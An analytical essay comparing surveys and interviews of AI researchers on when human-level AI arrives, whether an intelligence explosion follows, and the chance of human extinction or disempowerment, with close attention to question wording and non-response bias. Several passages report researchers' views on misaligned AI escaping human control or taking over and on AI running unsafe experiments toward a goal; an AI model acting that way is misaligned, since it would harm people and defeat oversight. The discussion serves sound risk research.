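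Grace and colleagues say they don't know what causes the gap. If the two terms describe the same event, the gap is a framing effect, but respondents may not think of tasks and jobs as so closely linked. The questions also differed in other ways. Only the people asked about HLMI had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about FAOL first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then had to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job first might well have led them to give a later date for automating all jobs.

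The gap matters for the first reading because both questions cover inventing. Using the 2024 answers, a journalist could accurately report that researchers expect machines to surpass people at everything in 18 years or in 74 years. This 56-year gap is more than four times the 13-year shift between 2022 and 2023. Neither date can be called the experts' forecast until someone explains the gap.

Forecasts also depended heavily on whether the question fixed the years or the probabilities. In 2023, researchers asked to name years for set probabilities gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, while for those asked to give probabilities for set years, the figure was 34 years. The published date of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

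Grace and colleagues tried a third approach, which didn't ask for a date. They asked respondents how far their own area of AI had come towards human level since they started working in it, then extended that pace into the future. The median projection reached human level in 19 years, much closer to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI in 2023 than to the 93 years for FAOL. This slightly supports the HLMI forecast, but HLMI requires machines to match people in every area, so it should arrive when the slowest area reaches human level, not the typical one.

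Reporting a range is one way to avoid false precision. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining the two questions and giving two points on the resulting curve. Respondents gave a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048, and an 80% chance by 2103. This is much vaguer than "2047", but closer to what the researchers said.

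### Whether an intelligence explosion would follow

Three of the survey's questions bear directly on Good's argument. All three ask respondents to suppose that HLMI exists.

The first question presents a short version of the argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in less than five years. Respondents say how likely they think it is that this argument is "broadly correct". In another question, they estimate how likely it is that global technological progress will increase dramatically within 2 years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and within 30 years. In the last, they estimate how likely it is that AI will be vastly better than humans at all professions 2 years after HLMI, and 30 years after.

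| Question | Median in 2016 | Median in 2022 and 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The feedback argument is broadly correct | About even (41–60%) | About even (41–60%) |
| Progress increases dramatically within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% |
| Progress increases dramatically within 30 years of HLMI | 80% | 80% |
| AI is vastly better than humans 2 years after HLMI | 10% | 10% |
| AI is vastly better than humans 30 years after HLMI | 50% | 60% |

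Grace and colleagues conclude that the median respondent did not expect an intelligence explosion but thought there was a substantial chance of one. In 2016, the median answer on the feedback argument was "about even", but respondents disagreed widely. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on that round, states that 12% thought the argument quite likely to be correct, 17% likely, 21% about even, 24% unlikely and 26% quite unlikely. Half therefore thought it less likely than "about even", and the most sceptical answer was the most common.

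The wording also makes the argument easy to accept. In the argument, the loop "could" make progress ten times faster, and only if AI already does nearly all the research. A respondent could call that broadly correct and still think an explosion unlikely. The 20% chance of a dramatic increase within two years is better evidence of what respondents expect, though each had to decide how much faster counts as "dramatically".

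Good's conclusion doesn't depend on a fast explosion, however. If machines became vastly better than people at every profession, people would have as little need to invent whether the change took two years or 30. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that this would happen within 30 years of HLMI. So on the first reading, the typical researcher in these surveys thinks Good was more likely right than wrong about where HLMI would lead, but probably wrong about the speed. A median of 60% is far from a consensus.

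In *AI Impacts Survey*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that an AI that can beat people at literally everything would be vastly better than them on the day HLMI arrived. He says that putting only a 10% chance on this two years later "makes zero sense".

Mowshowitz is right about most tasks. HLMI arrives when machines pass people at the last task, and by then they would probably be far ahead at nearly everything else. But the question was about *all* professions, and machines might still be only a little better than people in the last few they master. A low figure for two years after HLMI is therefore less absurd than he suggests, although 10% does imply that the last professions would hold out for a surprisingly long time. He also finds contradictions among the probabilities respondents gave for what AI will be like in 2043, probably because they answered each question without checking it against the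 others.

### Extinction or disempowerment

AI Impacts addresses the second reading of "last invention" by asking researchers to estimate the probability of human extinction or disempowerment. In 2023, each respondent got one of three versions of the question.

| Cause of the extinction or disempowerment (2023) | Respondents | Median | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
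| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | 661 | 10% | 51% |

The mean for the general question, without a time limit, was 16.2%.

The bottom row should not have the highest median. Losing control of advanced AI is only one way AI could cause extinction or disempowerment. People could also use AI they fully control to build a weapon, for example. The general question covers all of these, so its answers should be at least as high. But describing how a disaster would happen may have made it easier to imagine, and so made it seem more likely.

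The difference between the groups is also smaller than it looks. People tend to give round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few respondents answer differently. Here, 47% of one group and 51% of the other gave at least 10%. Chance could explain that four-point difference, but it was enough to double the median because it took the share past half.

The medians also make the rise in researchers' estimates between 2023 and 2024 look much larger than it was. According to Portfolio, the median answer to the general question rose from 5% to 10%. But the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. Across all three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents gave at least 10% in 2024, compared with between 46% and 47% in 2023 when the figures in the table are combined.

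In 2024, 26% of respondents also put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 25% or higher, and the rest put it lower. Most of the researchers who answered therefore agreed that AI could plausibly be humanity's last invention in the second sense, and most also thought it probably won't be.

All respondents also answered a broader question. They had to suppose that HLMI exists and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". AI Impacts gave human extinction as an example of an extremely bad outcome. In 2023, the median for this outcome was 5%, the same as for the general extinction question, but the mean was only 9% and 38% of respondents gave at least 10%. Supposing that HLMI already exists should, if anything, make people more worried. The format probably explains part of the difference, because respondents had to leave room for four other outcomes.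 The wording may explain another part, because it didn't mention "disempowerment", and some people may count a permanent loss of power as bad but not extremely bad.

Answers to the broader question also show that many researchers are both optimistic and seriously concerned about AI. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely good one.

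Views on the two readings can also change separately. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected date of HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but respondents did not become more pessimistic about its effects. The mean probability they gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, and the share who gave it at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

### What worries researchers and how fast they want AI to advance

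AI Impacts also asked respondents about an argument by Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. Russell warns that with advanced AI, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". A system told to cure a disease as fast as possible might run dangerous experiments on people because nobody told it not to. In 2023, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on today than other AI problems.

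More of the researchers worry about ordinary dangers such as misinformation than about powerful AI with the wrong goals. In 2024, according to Portfolio, 83% of respondents thought that AI making it easy to spread false information, for example through deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. The figures for two scenarios involving AI with the wrong goals were 46% and 43%. Grace and colleagues note that a scenario may concern people because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both, and the question doesn't distinguish between these reasons. Someone could therefore worry more about misinformation, which is already common, and still put the chance of extinction at 10%.

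In the 2023 survey, 55% of respondents said that people's concerns about future risks from AI are due "almost entirely" or "to a large extent" to misunderstandings of AI research. Some presumably had popular ideas about killer robots in mind, and others the arguments of safety specialists, so it is hard to know which concerns they were rejecting. Still, researchers who give a 5 or 10% chance of extinction do not necessarily side with the people who warn about it most loudly.

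Researchers are almost evenly split on whether to slow AI progress, which may reflect disagreement about the danger. AI Impacts asked respondents what rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future.

| Preferred rate | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Slower | 35% | 34% |
| Current speed | 27% | 29% |
| Faster | 39% | 34% |

Respondents in 2023 had to assume that any change in the speed of progress would affect all projects equally. This ruled out a common argument against slowing down, that less careful competitors would take the lead, but more respondents still preferred faster progress than slower. By 2024, the share who wanted "much slower" progress had risen from 5% to 9%.

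Respondents agree much more about safety research. The share who want society to prioritise it more rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022, 70% in 2023 and 72% in 2024. But safety research is easier to support than a slowdown, because people can favour it without giving anything up.

### The people who did not reply

For the 2024 round, AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 email addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580 respondents. The results could be badly wrong if the people who replied think differently from those who didn't, a problem called non-response bias.

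Of the 1,489 people who answered an extinction question, 51%, or about 759, gave at least 10%. The share among all 19,874 people invited could be anywhere from about 4% to about 96%. It would be 4% if everyone else invited would have given less than 10%, and 96% if everyone else would have given at least 10%, leaving only the 730 or so who answered lower.

These bounds are approximate, because some of the people who did not reply were also ineligible. AI Impacts removed 23% of those who replied as ineligible. If the same proportion of the whole list was ineligible, about 15,300 eligible researchers remain and the bounds become 5% and 95%, which still rule out almost nothing.

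Both extremes are very unlikely, however, because each would require thousands of researchers who didn't respond to agree with one another completely. In the discussion under *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a post about the 2023 results, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asked the more useful question of how large the bias might be in numbers.

One way to approach this is to ask how much more willing worried researchers would have to be to reply. Let p be the true share of researchers who would give at least 10%, and suppose they are k times as likely to reply as everyone else. Their share of the replies is then

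kp / (kp + 1 − p)

Setting this equal to 51% gives the value of k needed for each possible true share.

| True share giving at least 10% | How many times as likely to reply they would have to be |
|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 |
| 30% | 2.4 |
| 20% | 4.2 |
| 10% | 9.4 |

In an example matching the third row, 200 of 1,000 invited researchers are worried. If 51 of them and 49 of the other 800 reply, the response rate is 10% and worried researchers make up 51% of the replies, as in the real survey. About one in four of the worried researchers would then have replied, compared with one in sixteen of the others.

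A 1.6-fold difference seems quite possible, since people who worry about the future of AI have an extra reason to fill in a survey about it. If that were the only bias, the true share would be 40% instead of 51%, and the main conclusion would hardly change. A ninefold difference is much harder to believe. The bias could also run the other way, if researchers who think the fears are exaggerated were more eager to say so. So the survey is good evidence that a substantial minority of published researchers give at least 10%, but weak evidence that a majority do.

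AI Impacts took some steps to reduce the bias, such as paying participants, which gives people without strong opinions a reason to take part. A commenter in the same discussion suggested paying more and inviting fewer people, perhaps $100 each for 4,000 randomly chosen researchers. This could have worked better than a larger survey. If 40% of the 4,000 replied, AI Impacts would have about as many answers as it received in 2024, and the extreme bounds around a result of 51% would narrow from 4–96% to about 20–80%.

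Grace and colleagues also tested for the bias in 2023 by comparing response rates across groups, and found that most were similar. They report that seniority made little difference to how people rated the chance of an extremely bad outcome, and that respondents from the four newly added venues had similar opinions to those from NeurIPS and ICML. However, people who took their first degree in Asia have consistently expected HLMI much sooner than people who took theirs in North America.

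These checks make it less likely that one kind of researcher distorted the results, but they rely on facts the team could find out about people who didn't respond. Nobody can look up how worried a researcher is about AI, so the checks can't detect whether worried researchers replied more often than others with similar careers. The response rate also fell from 15% in 2023 to 10% in 2024.

Some criticism concerns how few people answered the questions that made headlines. In 2022, only 149 of the 738 respondents answered the general extinction question. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that everyone who completed the survey considered two questions about outcomes similar to extinction, the general one about long-run impacts and one of the more direct versions. The 2023 survey collected answers to four such questions from thousands of researchers, with a median of 5% on three and 10% on the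 other.

This addresses the complaint about small numbers and makes it unlikely that the result depends on the wording of one question. It doesn't address non-response, because the same people answered all four questions. If worried researchers were more likely to take part, their answers would have raised every median.

Critics in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* argue that asking for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI poses such a threat, and that talk of speculative disasters distracts from harms AI already does, such as discrimination and the loss of privacy. The second objection does not affect whether the survey measured opinions correctly. But AI Impacts' own data gives some support to the first, since the mean probability was 16.2% when respondents considered only extinction and disempowerment, and 9% when they had to weigh an extremely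 bad outcome against better ones. Even with the more balanced question, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

The sample has another gap that a higher response rate would not fix. Portfolio argues that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies have published less and less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list. Including more of these researchers would probably have produced an earlier HLMI date, since their employers are trying to build such systems and attract people who think it can be done soon. The effect on the extinction estimates is harder to guess, because these companies employ both safety specialists who are unusually worried and engineers who are not.

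The answers are also old by the field's standards. Respondents completed the 2024 survey two months before Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the earlier of the two models Cunningham and colleagues used to test whether AI was speeding up its own development. They had not seen the progress of 2025 and 2026, so even if 2042 accurately summarized researchers' views at the end of 2024, it may no longer do so.

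## Surveys cited for the opposite view

People who think the danger from AI is exaggerated, or that human-level AI is far away, tend to cite surveys other than those by AI Impacts. In one, most researchers doubted that today's methods would lead to AGI. In another, only 3% named existential risk as their biggest worry. In a third, AI experts were far more optimistic about the technology than the American public. None of these results shows that experts reject either reading of "last invention".

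### Doubts about scaling

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a scientific society for AI researchers. In 2024 its president, Francesca Rossi, invited 24 experienced researchers to assess the state of the field. The society also surveyed its wider community, and 475 people replied. It published the panel's report in March 2025, with a summary of the survey answers in each chapter (AAAI, 2025).

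In the best-known result, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI (as quoted in O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026, *What are AI researchers worried about?*). Scaling up means making models larger and training them with more data and computing power.

Live Science made the result sound stronger and narrower. Its headline, *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree*, changes "unlikely" to "dead end", and the article replaces "current AI approaches" with "large language models", which are only one of those approaches. RTInsights covered the same survey under the title *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* (2025).

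A researcher can doubt that scaling will produce AGI and still think AGI is likely. Suppose she gives scaling a 20% chance of producing AGI by 2050 and thinks that, if it fails, new methods have a 50% chance of doing so by then. She would answer "unlikely" to AAAI's question, but her overall probability of AGI by 2050 is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%.

Other answers suggest that many respondents did have new methods in mind. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic, meaning they use explicit rules and logic. When AAAI asked how to make AI systems more factual, 73% rated research on new neural network architectures as important or very important. The panel itself concludes, in its chapter on robots and other AI systems with bodies, that there seem to be "no intrinsic obstacles" to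 human-level performance or beyond.

In their own survey, O'Donovan and colleagues asked more than 4,000 researchers more directly whether AGI is inevitable. Of these, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% chose neither. The question included no date or definition of AGI, so the result can't support a forecast, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that most researchers think AGI is impossible.

Stuart Russell, who helped organise the AAAI report, doubts scaling but still fears where AI is going. He told Live Science that gains from scaling had been "incremental and expensive" since soon after the release of GPT-4. He also co-chaired the report's chapter on ethics and safety, which sets out the argument that machines more capable than people would very likely pursue the wrong objectives and that people could not stop them. The chapter quotes Alan Turing's 1951 prediction that "we should have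 to expect the machines to take control".

AAAI also asked what researchers should aim for. According to O'Donovan and colleagues, 77% prioritized designing AI systems "with an acceptable risk-benefit profile", and 23% prioritized pursuing AGI directly. These preferences about research don't show whether respondents expect AGI or how dangerous they think it would be. Someone who thinks AGI is a fantasy and someone who thinks it could kill everyone would both have good reason to choose the first option. That option is also hard to reject, since few engineers would argue for an unacceptable balance of risks and benefits.

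The 76% may not be a share of all 475 respondents, because people could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a body. The percentages in the chapter on ethics and safety, such as 49.38% and 58.75%, are consistent with about 160 people answering. If 200 people answered the AGI questions, 76% would be 152 people, or 32% of all respondents. People who chose to answer questions about AGI may also have stronger views on it than those who skipped them.

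Most respondents were academics (67%), and 19% worked in corporate research. More than half were in North America, and about a fifth were students. The report's introduction gives no response rate, so it is hard to judge how well the 475 respondents represent the society, let alone the field.

The answers also predate the AI systems of 2026. Live Science reports that some respondents cited flattening benchmark scores and the fact that OpenAI's rumoured GPT-5 had never appeared. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, five months after the report came out. That removed one of the respondents' reasons, but it doesn't prove the 76% wrong, since GPT-5 was not AGI and a method can keep improving without reaching it.

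It is also unclear what would prove them wrong. The same article describes reasoning models, which spend more time and computing power on each question, as promising. If a later reasoning model reached AGI, some respondents would say that scaling had worked, while others would say that AGI had required a new approach.

### The biggest worry of 4,000 researchers

O'Donovan and colleagues, who work at University College London, object to asking researchers for the probability of a catastrophe. They think such questions hide how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. So they asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. They then sorted the 3,718 answers into categories by hand, placing some answers in two or three. These are some of the results:

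| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI, such as superintelligent or sentient systems | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Karanam, one of the team, wrote an article about the result titled *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not*. But the survey asked for only one worry, so it can't show that people are unconcerned about the worries they didn't name. No category reached 11%, and if leaving out a worry meant being unconcerned about it, about 93% of AI researchers would be unconcerned about jobs and 89% about malicious use.

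The 3.4% also leaves out some answers relevant to the second reading, because disempowerment and loss of control have their own categories. Adding them to existential risk gives at most 8.4%, or slightly less if some answers appear in more than one category. Some of the people worried about control were thinking of much more ordinary problems, so the true figure is probably between 3.4% and 8.4%. Combining the categories for malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use gives nearly 25% of answers, still about three times the 8.4% maximum.

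A researcher can give extinction a 10% probability and sincerely name something else as her biggest worry. Similarly, many people who insure their house against fire would say they worry more about the mortgage. The researcher might choose misinformation because it is already happening, because she is almost certain it will get worse, or because her own work could help reduce it.

If both surveys describe the same field, there must be many such researchers. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, 51% put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more, while 3.4% of respondents to O'Donovan and colleagues named existential risk. Even if that 3.4% all belonged to the 51%, they would make up only about one in fifteen of it, and the rest would have named something else. Using the broader figure of 8.4%, they would make up about one in six.

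This is still a surprising pattern. A 10% chance of losing all eight billion people alive equals an average of 800 million deaths, far more than most people expect from misinformation or unemployment. Someone who ranked worries by probability multiplied by harm would put extinction first. So either most researchers don't rank their worries that way, or many of the probabilities they give to AI Impacts are rough guesses they rarely think about otherwise. In either case, the answers to the open question are good evidence that extinction is not on most researchers' minds when they think about AI, but weak evidence about how likely they consider it.

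Among researchers who think AGI is inevitable, 5% worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who don't. Hype was the main worry for 2% of the first group and 10% of the second. But the first group was also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible.

### Who answered, and who refused

O'Donovan and colleagues listed 165,226 people who had recently published papers in four AI-related sections of the preprint site arXiv. In the summer of 2024, they invited a random 99,516 of them to take the survey. The group extends well beyond the leading conferences that AI Impacts uses, and includes scientists in other fields who apply AI and social scientists who study it. About 77% of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

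O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which matches the 7,595 people who started the survey. AI Impacts reports 4%, which matches the 4,260 people whose answers were analysed. The 4% figure is better for judging the results, because people who dropped out or whose answers were excluded don't affect them.

AI Impacts also complains that the London team doesn't appear to report any attempt to reduce or measure non-response bias. AI Impacts is not a neutral judge, since O'Donovan and colleagues had criticised its survey, but the complaint is fair. The London team did not pay participants and acknowledges that people interested in its questions were probably more likely to answer them.

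The wording of a survey can also discourage people from responding. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI and a member of its 2025 panel, was among the researchers AI Impacts invited in 2023. According to Scientific American, he declined after reading the questions because he thought many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If many others did the same, the AI Impacts results overstate how worried researchers are. A survey that asks mainly about copyright, regulation and the role of the public could understate it, if researchers preoccupied with extinction skipped the survey because it barely covered their concerns.

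One refusal can't show how large either effect is, but it is a rare case in which a non-respondent's opinion is known, and that opinion was on the sceptical side.

### Optimism among experts

In 2024 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 1,013 AI experts and 5,410 US adults, and interviewed some of the experts in depth. Pew reports in *How the US public and AI experts view artificial intelligence* that the public sample came from a panel recruited through random sampling of home addresses.

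| Opinion | Experts | US public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 47% | 11% |
| More concerned than excited | 15% | 51% |

The first row comes from *AI experts are optimistic, but Americans are wary, Pew survey shows* (2025), and the other two from eWeek. The gap between experts and the public is large. Researchers in the London survey were also more positive than the public. Of these researchers, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57% of the public in an earlier British survey.

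None of these questions is about extreme outcomes. A patient with a 90% chance of being cured by an operation and a 10% chance of dying from it may well expect it to do her good and be more hopeful than afraid, without thinking it is safe. Similarly, an expert could give AI an 80% chance of making the country much better off, a 10% chance of making little difference and a 10% chance of killing everyone. That expert would still naturally answer "positive" to Pew's question.

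The AI Impacts surveys found many researchers with such mixed views, and so did a survey that didn't ask for probabilities. Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025), as described by O'Donovan and colleagues, grouped 2,352 AI scientists by how they saw the technology's risks and benefits. The largest group, at 40.9%, saw both as high, compared with 21.2% of the public. Only 20.6% of the scientists were simply positive.

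Pew also asked only about the next 20 years, and an expert who fears superintelligence but expects it in 2060 could reasonably expect those years to go well. The phrase "daily life" narrows the other question further, because it makes people think of the tools they use at home and at work.

Comparing the experts with the public also makes the experts look more optimistic than they were. More than four in ten did not say that AI would have a positive effect on the country, and fewer than half were more excited than concerned. Pew Research Center (2025) also reports that the experts, like the public, wanted more personal control over AI and worried that regulation would fall short. Pew's figures contradict the claim that most AI experts are gloomy about the technology, but they do not show how many of the optimists also see a serious chance of disaster.

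### A small poll from 2026

These surveys all predate the rapid progress of 2026. In October of that year, the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers about self-improving AI, but that is a very small sample. Even if Cybernews had chosen them at random from the whole field and all had replied, the margin of error would be about 10 percentage points, so a result of 55% would be consistent with anything from 45% to 65%. For a subgroup of 20, such as company staff, the margin would be about 22 points.

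A larger sample would reduce that error but would not correct for an unrepresentative group. A poll about self-improvement also cannot settle the second reading, which depends on alignment too.

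## Interviews with 25 researchers about automating AI research

The AI Impacts surveys show that researchers disagree about Good's feedback loop, but multiple-choice answers don't explain why. To find out why, Severin Field interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Field, Douglas and Krueger published the results in March 2026 in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*.

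### Who took part

The team invited 182 people to be interviewed, and 25 (14%) agreed. The team found seven of the 25 by searching Google Scholar for phrases such as "recursive self-improvement" and "intelligence explosion", and eight through workshops at two large machine learning conferences. The other ten came through professional contacts and recommendations. Field asked participants to suggest people who might disagree with them.

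| Group | Participants | Roles |
|---|---|---|
| Leading AI companies, current staff | 7 | Research scientists |
| Leading AI companies, former staff | 4 | Research scientists |
| Universities | 9 | 3 professors, 1 postdoctoral fellow, 5 PhD students |
| Other companies | 3 | 2 scientists at large technology companies, 1 start-up founder |
| Nonprofits | 2 | 1 forecasting researcher, 1 research scientist |

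The "leading" companies were xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper describes all 25 participants as leading researchers, but more than half of the academics were PhD students. Some of the differences between company and university researchers may therefore be due to seniority.

Field read the transcripts, labelled recurring ideas, and counted how many transcripts contained each. To classify people's overall positions, the team gave Anthropic's model Claude one anonymised transcript at a time and allowed it to mark a position as unclear. Field developed the labels alone, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed. The counts include only what people brought up. For example, eleven participants mentioned computing power as a possible limit on automation, but the other 14 did not necessarily think it was plentiful.

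### What AI would automate first

Seventeen participants described much the same path, in which AI gets better at programming, then takes over parts of research projects while people set the direction, and finally runs whole projects by itself. Participant 12, a professor in China, expected that by then "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies would try to remove people from the process.

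Fifteen of the researchers distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Many said AI lacked creativity. Two thought AI could easily produce ideas but would struggle to tell good ones from bad. Participant 17, a PhD student, added that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, while models tend to learn what is typical in their data.

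People can easily misjudge which tasks will be hard to automate. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* points out that designing algorithms seemed one of the safer jobs until AlphaEvolve began doing it. Negotiating for access to a collection of undigitised scientific papers may take longer to automate.

Participants also named milestones that would change their minds. Coding came up most often, in eight transcripts. Participant 12 was waiting for a model that could write 10,000 lines of entirely correct code. Several people cited METR's "time horizon", which measures the tasks AI can complete by how long they take a person. Participant 1, a company researcher, was watching for a horizon of 40 hours, "maybe" five doublings away, which implies a starting point of 1.25 hours. Participant 1 assumed four months per doubling, which would put the milestone about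 20 months away, around spring 2027.

Two participants named other milestones that were harder to date, and they could reach opposite conclusions from the same year of progress. Participant 25, at a nonprofit, wanted to see AI train a small language model with very little human help. Participant 21, at a large technology company, would take the prospect of an explosion more seriously if models got better at judging research ideas in fields they had not been trained on.

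### How many saw a serious risk

Twenty of the 25 researchers identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Eighteen worried that it would amplify other dangers. "It just speeds up other threat models," said Participant 25. Seventeen feared that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it. Six worried that whoever automated research first would gain too much power, and six worried that people would lose their jobs or their relevance.

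The interview questions probably raised some of these numbers. Field asked whether participants saw any risks from automated AI research, or ways in which it might be "significantly amplifying other risks". The second half of that question suggests the answer 18 people gave. The study also defined the technology broadly, as AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to developing the most advanced models, so participants could have had different things in mind, from a better coding assistant to a laboratory with no human staff.

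Field did not ask the researchers for a probability of extinction. Someone could call automated AI research a severe and urgent risk because it would lead to worse cyberattacks, without expecting it to end or disempower humanity. That 20 of the 25 researchers called it severe and urgent is evidence of serious concern about the feedback loop, but only indirect evidence on the second reading of "last invention".

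### Whether the loop would run away

Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported that all but two of the 25 researchers said automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion. Field and colleagues made the weaker claim that all but two were comfortable discussing, or at least speculating about, an explosion as though it would follow naturally from automation.

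Only two participants clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better successor, but 16 expressed scepticism about explosive growth at some point in their interviews. At least 14 of those sceptics therefore thought recursive self-improvement was at least possible. In a later essay, *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, Field (2026) explains that the disagreement is about the word "recursive". Participants accepted that AI can improve AI development, but disagreed over whether the improvements would build on one another fast enough to cause explosive growth.

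Those who expected a clear path to automated research gave several reasons:

- Participant 13, a professor, saw much of AI research as "a humongous search" through possible designs and settings, which AI could carry out with enough computing power.
- Participant 1 thought that the crucial threshold was a model's ability to judge its own answers. Once models passed it, human time would no longer limit progress.
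- Participant 10, who used to work at a leading company, pointed to experience. Inside the companies, people remembered the arguments against further progress from two and four years earlier, and "they just turned out to be false".

The doubters had their own reasons:

- Participant 17 did not think current language models could come up with ideas that change the direction of a field, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such ideas in advance.
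- Eleven people mentioned limited computing power and five mentioned limited data, though some of them saw these as engineering problems that companies could solve.
- Participant 23, a start-up founder, noted that models are excellent at some things and poor at others. A system that tried to improve itself could get stuck on whatever it was bad at.
- Participant 6, a company researcher, rejected the "all or nothing view" in which self-improvement suddenly starts working one day, and expected gradual change.

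Participants 13 and 17 may both be right. A search can find the best design among the options it covers, while a new paradigm adds options that nobody had thought of. AI could therefore automate much of today's research without producing a new paradigm. Participant 17 still expected AI to find significantly better ways of training models within one or two years.

Participant 10's argument is a good reason to distrust confident scepticism, but overcoming past obstacles doesn't guarantee overcoming the next one. AI also has a long history of optimists who turned out to be wrong. Participant 17's argument is weakened by the fact that human scientists can't reliably recognise great ideas in advance either. They make breakthroughs partly by trying many things. AI could try far more, but each attempt uses computing power. The doubts about judgement and computing power therefore reinforce each other,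 since the worse AI is at judging ideas, the more experiments it has to run.

### Company and university researchers

Of the 21 participants who gave a clear answer, 12 expected current trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers, according to Field. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to that point, while academics more often thought reaching it would take a conceptual breakthrough. All seven current company researchers said they regularly discussed self-improving AI at work, but many academics had given it little thought.

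However, the divide was not absolute. Only nine participants were academics, so at least seven of the 16 who voiced scepticism worked outside universities. And 20 of the 25 participants saw a severe and urgent risk, so at least four of the nine academics must have seen one.

Participants offered several explanations for the difference. Company researchers had seen progress firsthand, and people who believed in the technology were more likely to join a company. Companies also have an incentive to exaggerate to investors. University researchers face the opposite pressure. Participant 18, a PhD student, said that academics who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

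If inside knowledge explains the difference, company researchers' opinions deserve extra weight. The four former employees offer a rough test of this, because they had inside knowledge but no longer worked at the companies. Their views on the path to automation were mixed, which suggests that inside knowledge alone does not determine what researchers believe. But four is a very small sample, and some may have left because they already had doubts.

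Participants also reported more scepticism in China, Germany and Britain than in Silicon Valley. That is mostly their impression of other people's opinions, so it is weak evidence about those countries.

### Secrecy and regulation

Participants also disagreed about whether companies would release AI that could do AI research. Of the 20 who clearly addressed this, 10 expected companies to keep it for themselves, 4 expected a public release, and 6 gave qualified answers. Those who expected companies to keep it often said a release would help competitors, while those who expected a release pointed to companies' need for revenue and investment.

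The abstract gives a higher figure, with 17 of 25 expecting companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use. A co-author repeated it in an opinion piece for Common Dreams. The figure is hard to reconcile with the detailed results, because adding all six qualified answers to the ten gives only 16.

Participants were split on "red lines", limits that would trigger a strong response from developers or governments if AI crossed them. Participant 24, the forecasting researcher, said that a line must be concrete to be enforceable, but that a more concrete line matches the danger less closely.

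Transparency was more popular than red lines, though it is unclear by how much. In the results, five participants clearly preferred transparency. According to the abstract, "almost all" favoured transparency measures, and Field writes in his essay that participants "universally agreed" on making AI development more visible to the government and the public. These statements could all be true, because a person can support both transparency and red lines, but only the first includes a count.

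### What 25 interviews can show

In the AI Impacts surveys, the median researcher thought the argument for an intelligence explosion had about an even chance of being broadly correct. A researcher could give that answer because they doubt that AI can be creative, think computing power will run short, or have hardly considered the question. The interviews make it possible to tell these researchers apart. In the interviews, believers and doubters often agreed on which parts of research would be hardest to automate.

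Interviews can also reveal disagreement within a group that looks united from outside. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) reports on 17 interviews with AI safety experts. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but the interviewers found more opposition to such views than they had expected.

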